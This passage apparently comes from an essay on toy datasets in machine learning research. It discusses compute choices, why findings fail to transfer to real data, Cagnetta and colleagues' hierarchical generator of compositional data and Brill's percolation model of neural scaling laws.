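The objection about GPUs applies even more strongly to signals of 40 points. Training hundreds of models in parallel, as in the post, largely answers it because the combined calculation is big enough to keep the GPU busy. According to the post, though, the parallel code can slow down a researcher who is still changing the details of a method. For a single small model, a CPU is often fast enough.

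Whether a finding transfers depends on the kind of data as well as its difficulty. The preference for shape over texture on Hermann and Lampinen's generated images did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The edge filter that did well on the XAI-TRIS tetrominoes gave its highest scores to areas outside the lesions in brain scans. Changing the image generator slightly might have revealed these problems, but training a larger network on the same toy images would not have.

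### Generating data with layered structure

In natural images and language, small parts combine into larger ones. Strokes form letters, letters form words, and words form sentences, with some variation allowed at each level. Several researchers have written generators that give toy data this structure, to make it more like the data that large models learn from.

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) use a program that applies random rules. It starts with a class label and replaces it with a short sequence of symbols, chosen from several equivalent sequences. It then replaces each symbol in the same way, and so on for a fixed number of levels. If every symbol becomes two symbols, with four equivalent pairs to choose from, three levels produce a sequence of eight symbols. The program makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices along the way, so each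 class has 4⁷ = 16,384 versions, and ten classes have 163,840 in total.

A learner that treated every version as a separate case would need to see most of them. A deep network can instead learn at the lowest level which pairs are equivalent, then use that to find the equivalent pairs one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of examples a deep convolutional network needs grows as

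(number of classes) × (equivalent sequences)^(levels),

which is 10 × 4³ = 640 in this case, leaving out constants. These data can therefore test something that MNIST-1D can't, which is whether a network benefits from depth because its layers match the levels of the data.

Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) takes a different approach, based on percolation theory, which studies what happens when links between points exist at random. In a tree where every point has two possible branches, each present with probability *p*, each generation has on average 2*p* times as many points as the one before. If *p* is below ½, every connected cluster is finite and most are small, while above ½ some clusters grow without end. At exactly ½, there are clusters of every scale, and a cluster that grows from a given point is about one-eighth as likely to have 4,000 points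 as 1,000.

In Brill's model, clusters represent groups of related data. Depending on the links, the data form either one dominant connected structure or many separate subtasks, of which a few are large and most are small. In both cases, Brill predicts that a model's error falls as a power law in the amount of training data, as it does for large neural networks across many tasks. Brill tested the theory by training regression models on small datasets from percolation simulations.

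The percolation model is appealing because it needs few assumptions. Its mixture of large and small structures comes from random links, so nobody has to design it level by level. But many kinds of data can produce a power law, so a matching curve is weak evidence that natural data have this structure. Cagnetta and colleagues' rules are far more regular than sentences and photographs, because they give every symbol equally many equivalent sequences and every example the same number of levels.
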